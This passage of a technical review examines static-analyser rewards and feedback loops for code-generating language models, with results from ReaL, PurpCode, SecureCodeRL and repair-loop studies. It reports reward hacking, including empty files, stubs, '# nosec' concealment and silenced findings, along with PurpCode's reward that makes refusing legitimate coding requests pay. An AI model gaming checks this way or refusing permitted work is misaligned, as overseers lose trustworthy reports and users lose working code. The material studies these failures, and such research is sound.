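    kinds = (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)
    names = [n.name for n in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(n, kinds)]
    return "parsed" if expected in names else "function missing"
```

The script catches every exception because deeply nested code can exhaust the parser without containing a syntax error. For the lookup task, `expected` would be `find_user`.

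Deciding when to reject a program based on its error list requires some judgement. Trail of Bits, a security company, warns in its scanning instructions that a partial scan presented as complete is "worse than no scan". But rejecting every program with a diagnostic would have excluded 79% of the C and C++ cases in Tang and colleagues' main analysis. Rejecting any file with a syntax error seems reasonable for Python, because a Python parser needs no headers or build settings. For C and C++, it may be better to check whether the skipped code overlaps with the function the task asked for.

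A list of scanned files can't prove that the analyser examined a particular function. To test this, a developer can add a flaw that the analyser should catch to a copy of the function and check that the analyser reports it. This is called a positive control. Tang and colleagues used positive controls when they tested CodeQL's queries for null pointers. One query missed its control, so they drew no conclusion when it reported nothing in the real code. Running a control for every program would double the number of scans, so a developer might do it only for a sample.

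Parsing is still a very low bar. A file that contains only a comment parses, and so does this stub:

```python
def find_user():
    pass
```

Requiring the expected function excludes the comment but not the stub. The lookup that ignores the visitor's name, the injectable version that uses `replace`, and the version that hides its finding with `# nosec` also pass all five steps.

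## Training runs in which the analyser supplied the reward

A parse check can reject a program that the analyser never read, but only training runs can show whether a model learned to write such programs, and researchers have published few such runs. Yao and colleagues mention only in passing that their models learned to write no code, as do Liu and colleagues, and neither group counts the outputs. The most detailed measurements come from Yao and colleagues' ablation, a set of extra runs that each trained on one part of the reward.

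### ReaL's detector and reward

Yao and colleagues presented their method, ReaL, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained the 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions (0.5B, 3B and 7B) of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of coding models. The figures below come from the May 2025 preprint.

ReaL's security detector first rewrites a program so that each assignment creates a new variable, which makes it clear which value reaches which statement. It then searches the possible orders of execution for an unsanitised path from a user input to a dangerous call. The detector uses rules of thumb to recognise sanitisation, and it doesn't distinguish between separate calls to the same function. Yao and colleagues consider this good enough for short, self-contained programs.

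They used the detector on two benchmarks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 CWEs, and SafeSQL contains database tasks in which a careless query allows SQL injection. Their third benchmark, APPS+, consists of algorithmic puzzles unrelated to security. "Quality" there means that MyPy, a type checker for Python, reports no problems such as functions without type annotations. MyPy is also a static analyser, so APPS+ can show how a model responds to an analyser's reward but not how it treats vulnerabilities.

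The full reward combines the analyser with functional tests:

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function

Here r_quality is the all-or-nothing analyser score, and r_function is the share of unit tests that the program passes. ReaL averages the two parts, so α is ½. A program that doesn't run, for example because of a syntax error or an exception, gets −1 instead.

The table shows this reward for four versions of the user lookup, assuming that the detector flags the injectable one and the functional tests contain no attacks.

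| Output | Quality | Function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Injectable lookup | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Empty file | 1 | 0 | 0.5 or −1 |
| Missing bracket | – | – | −1 |

The empty file's reward depends on how the training system runs the tests. Python executes an empty file without error, so the file may count as a program that runs and fails every test. If the tests call `find_user` directly, Python raises an exception because the function doesn't exist, and the system may treat that as a failure to run. The −1 penalty therefore reliably deters broken syntax but may not deter missing code.

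### The run that ended in empty code

Yao and colleagues report that they added functional tests because, in early experiments that rewarded quality alone, the model learned to produce "trivial outputs", such as empty code or comments. Those experiments used prompts from CyberSecEval, whose code fragments are hard to run, so functional tests were difficult to add.

The paper directly reports that the model learned to produce degenerate output, but it doesn't give the model's size, the share of outputs that were empty or how that share changed during training. It also doesn't compare the run with one that lacked the analyser reward. The report is credible because the authors had no obvious motive to invent a failure and changed their method in response to it, but the share of empty outputs could have been 5% or 95%.

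### The quality-only ablation

In the ablation, Yao and colleagues trained each model on r_quality alone, on r_function alone and on both. The table shows the quality-only results, with the starting model's score before each arrow. All figures are percentages of held-out tasks. The last column gives the joint rate for the models trained on the hybrid reward.

| Benchmark | Model | Function | Quality | Joint | Joint, hybrid |
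|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7 → 4.4 | 21.8 → 99.8 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 29.1 |
| APPS+ | 3B | 49.9 → 46.6 | 14.1 → 93.8 | 9.8 → 44.3 | 52.4 |
| APPS+ | 7B | 59.0 → 56.5 | 15.8 → 94.4 | 10.8 → 54.1 | 62.0 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8 → 7.3 | 36.0 → 92.7 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 39.6 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0 → 15.9 | 33.5 → 90.2 | 11.0 → 12.2 | 60.4 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 29.9 → 34.1 | 39.0 → 83.5 | 11.0 → 28.7 | 61.6 |
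| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2 → 35.3 | 54.1 → 100 | 20.0 → 35.3 | 69.4 |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60.0 → 55.3 | 45.9 → 100 | 27.1 → 55.3 | 84.7 |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 64.7 → 63.5 | 88.2 → 100 | 58.8 → 63.5 | 85.9 |

The clearest failure is the 0.5B model on APPS+. After training, 518 of its 519 programs passed MyPy, up from 113, but the number that passed all their tests fell from 102 to 23. The number that passed both MyPy and the tests fell slightly, from 26 to 23.

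The 7B model had a very different result with the same reward and tasks. It lost 13 of its 306 working programs, and the number that were both clean and working rose from 56 to 281. About 40% of its programs were clean but failed their tests. The starting model already failed on 41% of the tasks, so these failures aren't a sign of reward hacking. Training seems mostly to have taught the 7B model to add correct type annotations to the programs it would have written anyway.

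On SecCodePLT+, where the detector looks for vulnerabilities, working programs fell from 21 to 12 out of 164 for the 0.5B model and from 46 to 26 for the 3B model, but rose for the 7B model. On SafeSQL, every model produced slightly fewer working programs, but its joint rate rose. Rewarding quality alone therefore substantially reduced functional correctness in three of the nine runs, all with the two smaller models. The worst of the three used a type checker rather than a security analyser.

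The functional tests were not part of the quality-only reward, so they are independent evidence that the 0.5B model got worse. The quality scores are not independent, because the detector that supplied the reward also scored the held-out tasks. A quality score of 100% on SafeSQL therefore means only that the detector flagged none of the 85 programs. A model that had learned to write queries in a form the detector misses would get the same score.

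The ablation also doesn't show what the 0.5B model's failed programs contained. They could have been empty files, stubs with perfect annotations or genuine but wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues write only that they kept "the overall training pipeline unchanged", which suggests that the −1 penalty for code that doesn't run stayed on. If it did, most of the 495 clean but failing programs probably ran and gave wrong answers or none, and the penalty was not enough to keep the programs correct. If it was off, some of them may have crashed. Broken syntax is unlikely either way, because MyPy reports a syntax error as an error.

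### Why the smallest model lost the most

The models may have differed because a weak model's genuine attempts rarely earn the reward, so training reinforces whatever else does. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes this pattern with a different reward. An early 7B model often copied the slow reference implementation it was meant to replace, or wrapped it in error-handling code. The paper suggests that when a model can't write a correct program, the hacked ones are likely the only outputs with a positive reward, and that GRPO then reinforces them disproportionately because it compares outputs within each group.

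That explanation only partly fits ReaL. The 0.5B model's first attempts on APPS+ were clean more often than the 7B model's (21.8% against 15.8%), so it had no shortage of clean programs to learn from. It may instead have lacked the ability to learn the proper repair, though nobody has tested this. Adding correct types to a program without changing the algorithm takes some skill, and writing less code may be easier for a model that lacks it.

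A larger model doesn't fully prevent reward hacking. *Kevin* switched to a 32B model, which still took a shortcut by speeding up the trivial operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones in the original library. *Kevin* stopped this by giving such answers a score of 0.

### The case for ReaL's detector

Removing the analyser from the reward harmed security more than removing the tests harmed function. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only functional tests on SafeSQL, the number of working programs from the 7B model rose from 55 to 74 out of 85, but the number that passed the detector fell from 75 to 5. Only 3 programs both worked and passed, down from 50 before training. The smaller models also ended with quality scores below 10%. Functional tests are a proxy reward too, and the injectable lookup would pass them.

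With both parts of the reward, the 0.5B model on APPS+ reached a joint rate of 29.1%, more than six times the quality-only figure. The gain was smaller for the 7B model, from 54.1% to 62.0%. Yao and colleagues also show the 0.5B model's answers to one SafeSQL task at different points in training. Its first query was injectable and did not match the task. A later one used placeholders but still had the wrong condition, which the model had corrected by the end. So a model can learn the real repair from an analyser's reward, at least when tests accompany it.

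They also compared the detector with safety unit tests as the source of r_quality. These tests run a program on malicious inputs, and both benchmarks provide them. Models trained with the detector did better on every measure at every size. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model reached a joint rate of 61.6% with the detector and 31.7% with the safety tests.

That comparison favours the detector-trained model, because the detector scored the quality of both models. But that model also passed the functional tests more often (75.6% to 63.4%), and this result doesn't depend on how security is measured. Perhaps the detector gives a more consistent signal than a handful of attacks.

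Results from ordinary fine-tuning also cast doubt on the detector's accuracy. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on SecCodePLT+'s reference solutions, which are supposed to be safe. These models passed the functional tests on 87% to 89% of tasks, a higher rate than ReaL's at every model size, yet the detector rated only about half of their programs safe. Either the models failed to copy the safe parts of the references, or the detector flags a lot of safe code. If it's the latter, some of ReaL's advantage over fine-tuning comes from training on the same detector that was used to evaluate it.

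### A rerun with independent tests

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained the 3B and 7B models on SecCodePLT+, with ReaL's detector as half the reward and the unit-test pass rate as the other half. They then scored held-out programs with the benchmark's own unit and safety tests, which had supplied no part of the reward. The result is the share of programs that passed both sets of tests.

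In the rerun, the detector-trained models reached 38.75% at 3B and 57.13% at 7B, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 60.4% and 61.6% with the detector as judge. The large gap at 3B suggests that the choice of judge affected the scores, but the studies also used different training algorithms (GRPO in the rerun, PPO in the original), so the gap can't all be attributed to the judge.

The course of training is better evidence. The 3B model's reward kept rising while its held-out joint rate eventually declined, even though functional tests made up half the reward. Le and colleagues call this consistent with overoptimisation, in which a model keeps improving on the proxy after it has stopped improving on the real goal.

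They also trained the same models with their own security reward, FALCON, changing nothing else. FALCON runs attack scripts against each program and removes the security reward only if the record of the run contains a violation. Models trained with it reached 49.27% at 3B and 68.70% at 7B. Averaging FALCON with ReaL's detector raised these scores to 57.25% and 70.87%, so the detector evidently contributes something that the attack scripts don't.

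In FALCON, Le and colleagues give the full security reward to any program without an observed violation, including one that their scripts couldn't exercise at all. An empty file therefore gets full marks for security from FALCON too, so FALCON's advantage probably doesn't come from deterring empty code. More likely, the detector rewards some vulnerable programs that a real attack exposes, or its false alarms push the model away from code that works. The first would be a step towards learned concealment, but Le and colleagues didn't describe the failing programs. They also have an interest in the result because they are proposing the competing reward, though they did repeat each run with three random seeds.

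### PurpCode and the 0.8 reward for refusing

PurpCode's models are larger, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues first fine-tune a model on examples that reason through security rules, and then apply reinforcement learning with CodeGuru as the analyser. At first the reward was all-or-nothing. They report that models then "learn that generating no code is always 'secure'", and changed the reward for secure-coding prompts to

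- 1 if the response contains code and CodeGuru reports nothing,
- 0.8 if the model refuses and writes no code,
- 0 if the code has a finding.

They kept a reward for refusing because a model should turn down malicious requests, and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code.

Suppose that a genuine attempt at some prompt gets a clean report with probability q. The expected reward for an attempt is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Under the first reward, writing no code earned 1, so it paid at least as well as any attempt. Under the new one it earns 0.8, so refusing still pays whenever

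q < 0.8.

GRPO scores each response relative to its group's average, but this doesn't change the threshold. In a group with both refusals and attempts, a refusal scores above the expected average exactly when q is below 0.8.

The repair therefore reduces the incentive without removing it. After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, CodeGuru classified 68.2% of the 14B model's responses on CyberSecEval as secure. If q had the same value on a training prompt, the model would have gained 0.318 by writing no code under the first reward and 0.118 by refusing under the second. On many training prompts q was probably lower, because Liu and colleagues wrote them to induce vulnerable code. They also removed prompts already used in fine-tuning if more than 70% of sampled responses had passed the checks, since a model learns little from easy prompts. This left prompts on which an attempt had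 a lower expected reward than a refusal, at least early in training.

The 0.8 threshold applies to each prompt separately, so a model that writes secure code 90% of the time overall still gains by refusing the prompts on which it succeeds half the time. The reward is the same whether the model refuses a malicious request or a legitimate one that is hard to do securely. This makes it harder to defend the threshold as sensible caution, with 0.8 as the confidence a model should have before it writes risky code. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that sends an email and adds that the code should ignore security measures. The model refuses, although it could have written a secure function.

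*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes a reward that includes a negative component for output that looks secure but is empty or far too short.

PurpCode also gives the full reward to code with a clean report, whether or not the code works. Unless the check for code excludes stubs, a `find_user` function that contains only `pass` earns 1, which is more than a refusal earns and at least as much as any honest attempt can earn.

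### What pushes back against refusing

Liu and colleagues use other training tasks to keep the model useful. Their reinforcement learning data has about 78,000 secure-coding prompts and 8,000 requests for help with attacks. It also has 46,000 ordinary programming tasks, on which the model scores 0 unless its code passes the tests, and 11,000 basic security questions. Another language model labels each answer to these questions as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and only appropriate answers earn a reward. A model that refused everything would earn no reward on the programming tasks and basic security questions, which make up about 40% of the prompts.

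These tasks don't change the 0.8 on a secure-coding prompt. They work only if the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, or if what it learns on one carries over to the other. In principle, a model could answer ordinary programming tasks and refuse anything that mentions passwords or databases.

To test for this, Liu and colleagues built XSCode, a set of 589 harmless coding requests that contain security-related words. A model's score is the share of requests it answers with code that passes CodeGuru's security checks. The 14B model's score rose from 84.7% before reinforcement learning to 97.3% after. On CyberSecEval's test for false refusals, the share of prompts it answered rose from 93.9% to 97.9%. So the incentive to refuse did not make the model refuse harmless requests more often. These tests don't measure how often it refuses legitimate requests that invite a vulnerability,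 where q is lowest and the incentive to refuse is strongest.

SafeCoder, an earlier fine-tuning method that Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, shows why refusals need to be measured separately. On CodeLMSec, a benchmark that judges code with CodeQL, the 14B model trained with SafeCoder gave secure responses 97.9% of the time, almost the same as PurpCode's 98.4%. But it answered only 26.3% of the prompts in the false-refusal test. On CWEval, which requires a program to be both functional and secure, it scored 20%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

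In PurpCode's own results, clean reports improved much more than the joint rate on CWEval. Between the starting model and the final one, the secure share on CodeLMSec rose from 39.6% to 98.4%, while the CWEval score rose from 48% to 52%. The CWEval gain came entirely from the fine-tuning stage, and reinforcement learning added nothing. The CWEval scores reported for the 14B models are all multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 tasks, so the gain may amount to one program. The final model was about as good as the starting one on ordinary programming benchmarks, so it hadn't simply stopped writing code.

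### Clean reports on broken code in SecureCodeRL

*SecureCodeRL*, a small pilot from January 2026, shows how broken code can receive credit. It uses a 1.3B model fine-tuned on programming puzzles from APPS+ and evaluates each version of the model on 20 prompts. Bandit reported no issues in any of the fine-tuned model's 20 programs, but only 9 were valid Python, so at least 11 of the clean reports were for code that Bandit could not have parsed.

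The model hadn't learned this from Bandit, since its fine-tuning involved no analyser reward.

The same effect is visible in a larger comparison that the paper made before training, using three models off the shelf.

| Model | Clean report | Valid syntax | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 48.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 83.4% | 14.3% |

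The worse a model was at writing valid Python, the more secure it looked. If findings came only from programs with valid syntax, the share of those programs with a finding was about 4.4% for DeepSeek, 1.0% for CodeLlama and 1.5% for StarCoder2. StarCoder2 then loses first place to CodeLlama. DeepSeek still has the most findings, so parse failures explain only part of the ranking. (The paper sometimes used simple text searches alongside Bandit in this comparison, which could have flagged some invalid programs too.)

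The main idea in *SecureCodeRL* is partial credit for function. If a reward pays only when every test passes, and almost no program passes, nearly every output scores 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. A program that computes the right answer but forgets to print it gets the same score as gibberish. According to the paper, about 60% of failures in its benchmark were wrong output and about 25% were no output at all, so many failures may have been close to working. The functional score therefore rises in stages. Functionality has a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, which gives these totals for a program with a clean report:

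| Stage reached | Functional score | Total with a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0 | 0.40 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T | 0.76 + 0.24 · k/T |

With partial credit, invalid syntax earns less than any other clean output, so the model has a reason to write code that parses. But the lower stages are easy to exploit. An empty file is valid and runs without an error, so it earns 0.64. A program that prints a single word earns 0.76. A program that passes every test earns 0.6, less than the empty file, if its findings are serious enough to reduce its security score to 0.

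The paper reports results for three versions trained with PPO. The share of valid programs was 15% for one, 25% for another and 60% for the third, which continued training from the 15% version. All 60 programs had clean reports. Only the third version passed any test, and only on one prompt.

The fall from 45% to 15% is weak evidence that the model learned to break its syntax to raise its Bandit score. The difference is six programs out of 20, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve if the two versions were equally good. The fine-tuned model's programs also had perfect security scores already, so breaking the syntax would not have raised the score on prompts like these.

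Another explanation is that the reward was nearly constant. The paper reports a mean reward of 0.40 for the fine-tuned model and for the two weaker PPO versions. Under the staged scores, the fine-tuned model's mean would have to be at least 0.45, because 9 of its 20 programs had valid syntax. A mean of 0.40 fits a functional score that counts only passed tests. If the weaker versions were trained on that score, valid and invalid programs would usually have earned the same 0.4, and the reward would not have stopped the model's syntax from deteriorating.

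No published work seems to document, with counts, a training run in which a model learned to write unparseable code to satisfy an analyser. Many developers may have blocked this behaviour from the start, as ReaL does with its −1 penalty. To detect it, a developer would need to log the share of outputs that parse at each stage of training, in runs with and without the analyser reward.

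## Analyser feedback without training

Developers can also use an analyser's report without training the model on it, either by keeping only the outputs with clean reports or by returning the findings to the model and asking for another attempt. Broken programs with clean reports still appear, and researchers have counted them more carefully here than in training runs.

### Why fixed weights don't prevent the failure

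The simplest method is to sample programs until one gets a clean report. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to the lookup prompt have a finding, 10% work and are secure, 5% are empty or broken, and 5% contain an injection that the rules miss. Sampling until the report is clean removes the 80% and leaves the rest in their original proportions, so the share of empty or broken programs becomes

0.05 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 25%.

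The share with a hidden injection also rises from 5% to 25%. As the penalty weight shrank towards zero, an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty would approach the same proportions.

This procedure optimises against the analyser, because it favours whatever gets a clean report, but it isn't learned reward hacking, because the model doesn't change. Without the analyser, the model would go back to writing empty or broken programs 5% of the time, whereas a model that had learned to write them would keep doing so, including on new prompts.

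Putting an analyser's findings in the prompt can have a stronger effect than selection, because it changes what the model writes. For example, Cao and colleagues' model silenced CodeQL's alerts only when the alerts were in its prompt. They had asked the model to hide the flaws, whereas a repair loop asks for a fix. But a loop that stops as soon as the analyser reports no findings will also stop if the model has hidden the flaw or deleted the flawed code instead of repairing it.

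### Six strategies and an unguided baseline

Lunghi and colleagues compared six strategies with a baseline that got no feedback. They measured security with independent oracles, not with the analysers that guided the models.

| Strategy | Role of the analyser | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Semgrep checks the code after each line | The finding, as a comment in the code |
| Steering | Semgrep checks the code after each line | The finding and a recommendation, in the prompt |
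| FDSP | Bandit checks the finished program | Bandit's report, from which it proposes several fixes |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | Semgrep checks the finished program | The same, with Semgrep's report |
| PromSec | Bandit scores each rewrite | An altered graph of the program, but no findings |
| Self-Refine | None | The model's own critique |

Comment and Steering are new, and both stop the model mid-program when the analyser reports a finding. Comment deletes the code back to the start of the current block and inserts a comment saying the model will avoid the issue. Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding to the end of the prompt, which tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same finding comes back, the model starts the program again. At most five rollbacks are allowed.

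In FDSP, Lunghi and colleagues discarded candidate fixes that didn't parse, so the loop couldn't accept the lookup with the missing bracket.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The three benchmarks differ in how often the analysers report findings and whether those findings are useful.

| Benchmark | Python tasks | Findings | Security oracle |
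|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Rare | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | The most common one contradicts the task | Exploits run against the live server |
| RiskyPy | 73 | Common, because the tasks were selected for them | A language model as judge |

The RiskyPy judge is the weakest of these oracles. Two software engineers labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 66% of them. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% and with the other on 72%. Its errors add noise to the RiskyPy results, but it doesn't apply the analysers' rules.

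### Fewer findings and fewer working programs

RiskyPy should be the easiest benchmark for analyser feedback, since nearly every task gives the analysers something to report. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 73 programs, with the published percentages converted to counts. "Clean" means neither Semgrep nor Bandit reported anything.

| Strategy | Flagged by Semgrep | Judged secure | Works | Works and clean | Works and judged secure |
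|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 35 | 53 | 13 | 23 |
| Self-Refine | 54 | 36 | 52 | 13 | 23 |
| Comment | 32 | 35 | 51 | 31 | 23 |
| Steering | 22 | 42 | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| FDSP | 6 | 49 | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | 1 | 51 | 34 | 34 | 20 |
| PromSec | 29 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FDSP with Semgrep cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of its programs were unflagged and broken. The loop didn't cause all of these failures, since 20 of the 73 baseline programs were already broken, but the number of broken programs rose to 39. All 34 working programs had clean reports, yet the judge considered 14 of them insecure.

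An independent security judge doesn't solve the problem if it doesn't check whether the programs work. The judge rated 51 of the loop's programs secure, up from 35, but the number that were both working and secure fell from 23 to 20. It rated 50 of PromSec's programs secure, but only one worked.

### Servers that no one can reach

On BaxBench, a single Semgrep rule did most of the damage. If the lookup were one of these applications, its last line might be:

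```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")
```

The address `0.0.0.0` makes the server accept connections from any network it is attached to. Semgrep's rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags it because it could expose the server to strangers. Models typically respond by changing it to a loopback address such as `127.0.0.1`, which limits connections to the same machine.

That change would be sensible for a test server on a laptop, but BaxBench runs each application inside a container, an isolated environment with its own network address, and sends its tests from outside. The task therefore explicitly requires `0.0.0.0`. With the loopback address, the server may start normally, but no request reaches it and every functional test fails.

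The exploits can't reach the server either. Even if the lookup is open to injection, a request for `' OR '1'='1` gets no reply, so the exploit fails and the application looks safe. The vulnerable query is still in the code, and the exploit will work once someone corrects the address. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Strategy | Works | Exploited | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
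| Baseline | 65.9% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Steering | 48.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | 44.0% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| FDSP | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

FDSP would be the best strategy if judged by exploits alone, because no attack succeeded on any application. However, it also left almost nothing working, which Lunghi and colleagues attribute to changes in the address. An exploit is an independent oracle here, but it can also fail because the program is broken, so a failed attack is evidence of security only if it reached working code.

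In 83 cases, this rule interrupted Steering and the baseline application worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, even though the prompt gave the task priority over the recommendation. Two of the three models removed it every time. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. The models tended to follow false alarms, whereas human developers often ignore them, which at least leaves their code intact.

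However, the models didn't always obey the instruction to ignore findings that contradict the task. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program builds while running, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that developers should remove such findings before the model sees them, because the instruction isn't reliable. They also suggest letting the model contest a finding by explaining why the task needs the behaviour.

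Overcompliance and reward hacking can both produce a broken program with a clean report, but overcompliance has a simpler explanation. The model acted on a warning in its prompt, and nothing suggests that it had found a weakness in the scoring.

### Clean reports rose more than security

The main result comes from RiskyPy, where Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP were each compared with the baseline on three models. The share of programs that worked and had clean reports rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, where FDSP added 13.7 points and Steering 11.9.

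With only 73 tasks, a real improvement can easily fall short of statistical significance. But the small sample doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the joint rate fell in seven of the other ten comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in two.

False alarms explain part of the difference between the two measures. Of the working baseline programs that the analyser flagged on RiskyPy, the judge considered 39% to 52% secure. If the model rewrites one of these to clear the finding, the count of clean programs goes up but the count of secure ones doesn't. In other cases, the model clears the finding but the program stays insecure. Lunghi and colleagues tried to measure how often this happened with Steering.

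### What "Silenced" means

They took each rule that interrupted a program and compared the final program with the baseline program for the same task. A case counts as "Silenced" if the rule no longer reports anything and the program works but is still insecure. It counts as "Solved" if the rule no longer reports anything and the program is both working and secure, when the baseline program was not.

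Between 6.2% and 8.5% of cases were Silenced, depending on the model. The oracle judges the whole program, so a case can count as Silenced even if the model fixed the flaw that the rule had found. For example, Steering might get a model to use a placeholder in the lookup, which properly removes the injection, while the program still lets any visitor read any user's record. Lunghi and colleagues therefore treat the rate as an upper limit on concealed flaws, and warn that the label doesn't necessarily mean a flaw was hidden.

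Their counts by rule suggest the true rate of concealment may be much lower. Of the 57 Silenced cases, 34 involved a rule against Python's standard XML parser, which can be vulnerable to malicious files. The usual repair is to swap in a safer parser, which is hard to fake, so in many of these cases the model probably made the repair but left another weakness in place.

The labels may also understate how many programs broke. Each case gets the first label that fits, and the first is "Did nothing", which covers any case where the baseline program was already secure. A secure server that became unreachable would therefore count as "Did nothing" instead of "Broke". This probably explains why only 38 cases for the address rule are labelled "Broke", even though the models removed the address from 79 applications that had worked.

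### Where the feedback helped

Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's joint rate on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share of programs judged secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. FDSP reached a slightly higher joint rate, 66.2%, but it used 9.8 times as many output tokens as the baseline, while steering used 1.7 times as many.

Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser, but used 18.3 times as many tokens as the baseline. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a capable model review its code again. An analyser seems to direct that review to the right places with fewer tokens.

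Neither Qwen model's joint rate improved significantly under any strategy on any benchmark. The larger model has five times as many parameters, but both broke programs in much the same way. The type of repair mattered more than model size. The rule that requires replacing the XML parser, which takes a local change, was the only one on which Steering solved more cases than it broke for more than one model. Steering solved 30 of 99 cases and broke 2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and solved 9 and broke 6 with Qwen2.5-72B.

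Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code, is harder to remove because the programmer has to write something to replace it. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. It often removed the dangerous call but couldn't write working code to replace it. Something similar may have happened to the smallest model in ReaL's quality-only training.

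On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working baseline programs failed a security test, but the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even if a model had used the feedback to repair every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure programs would have remained insecure.

### A repair loop with a test gate

Functional tests can stop a repair loop from exchanging a working program for a broken one. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, used them this way with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks. Their loop marks problems found by Bandit and Pylint (a general code-quality checker) directly in the program, and asks the model to fix them. It then compares the old and new versions by a fitness score:

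f(S) = −δ(S) if program S passes all its tests, and −∞ otherwise.

δ(S) is the total weight of the findings. A high-severity Bandit finding counts 30, a medium one 20 and a low one 10, while each Pylint message counts 3. The loop keeps the new version only if its fitness is at least as high, and runs for at most ten rounds.

In the version that showed the model two problems at a time, the share of programs that Bandit flagged as insecure fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%. Functionality fell, by contrast, in the loops that Lunghi and colleagues tested on RiskyPy.

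The gate guarantees that the pass rate can't fall, because once a program passes its tests, the loop replaces it only with another that passes. The pass rate can rise because the loop also shows the model the errors from failed tests. The same tests guide the loop and measure the outcome, so the model may have fitted its programs to them, a risk that Blyth and colleagues acknowledge. Bandit also both guides the loop and measures security.

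The gate also has a gap when the old and new versions both fail their tests, because the loop then keeps the one with the lower total weight of findings. About 63% of programs fail at the start. Suppose an injectable lookup also fails a test because of a bug. Its medium-severity Bandit finding counts 20. If the next version drops a bracket, Bandit can't parse the file and reports nothing. Pylint should report only a syntax error, which counts 3, so the loop would keep the version that can't run.

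Blyth and colleagues don't say whether this happened. The revisions introduced syntax errors 189 times, but syntax errors did not become more common overall. Pylint's report of a fatal error while checking a file was one of the few messages that did become more common.

### Repair loops and plain sampling at equal cost

A repair loop calls the model several times, so some of its advantage over a single attempt may come from the extra attempts. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested this by giving different techniques the same number of calls. One was a loop, modelled on Blyth and colleagues' method, that keeps a revision only if the program passes the example tests in the prompt and has fewer analyser findings.

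The comparison was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n programs. The procedure discards programs that fail the example tests and picks the one with the lowest weighted total of findings from the rest. Both methods optimise against the analysers, but only the repair loop shows the model the findings.

The table gives results for four calls per task, with best-of-4 before each slash and the repair loop after it. The CWEval and BaxBench scores are joint rates, and neither benchmark uses the analysers in its scoring.

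| Model | Programs with a security finding | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.2% / 13.8% | 78.2% / 79.9% | 60.5% / 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.8% / 16.1% | 48.1% / 53.1% | 34.0% / 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.6% / 15.4% | 55.4% / 56.3% | 40.1% / 38.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.3% / 16.5% | 50.4% / 52.7% | 37.1% / 36.3% |

The loop more than halved the share of programs with findings, but none of the differences on CWEval or BaxBench exceeded the margin of error. The margins are about 4 to 9 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible, particularly on CWEval, where all four models did slightly better. A language model judge rated the loop's code less readable and maintainable than best-of-4's for all four models. On code complexity, the loop did clearly better than best-of-4 with one model and clearly worse with another.

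Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with a reward for code that passes the tests and has no findings, which resembles ReaL's combined reward. The share of programs with a security finding was 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points lower than with best-of-4 from the untrained models. On CWEval and BaxBench, the differences were again within the margin of error.

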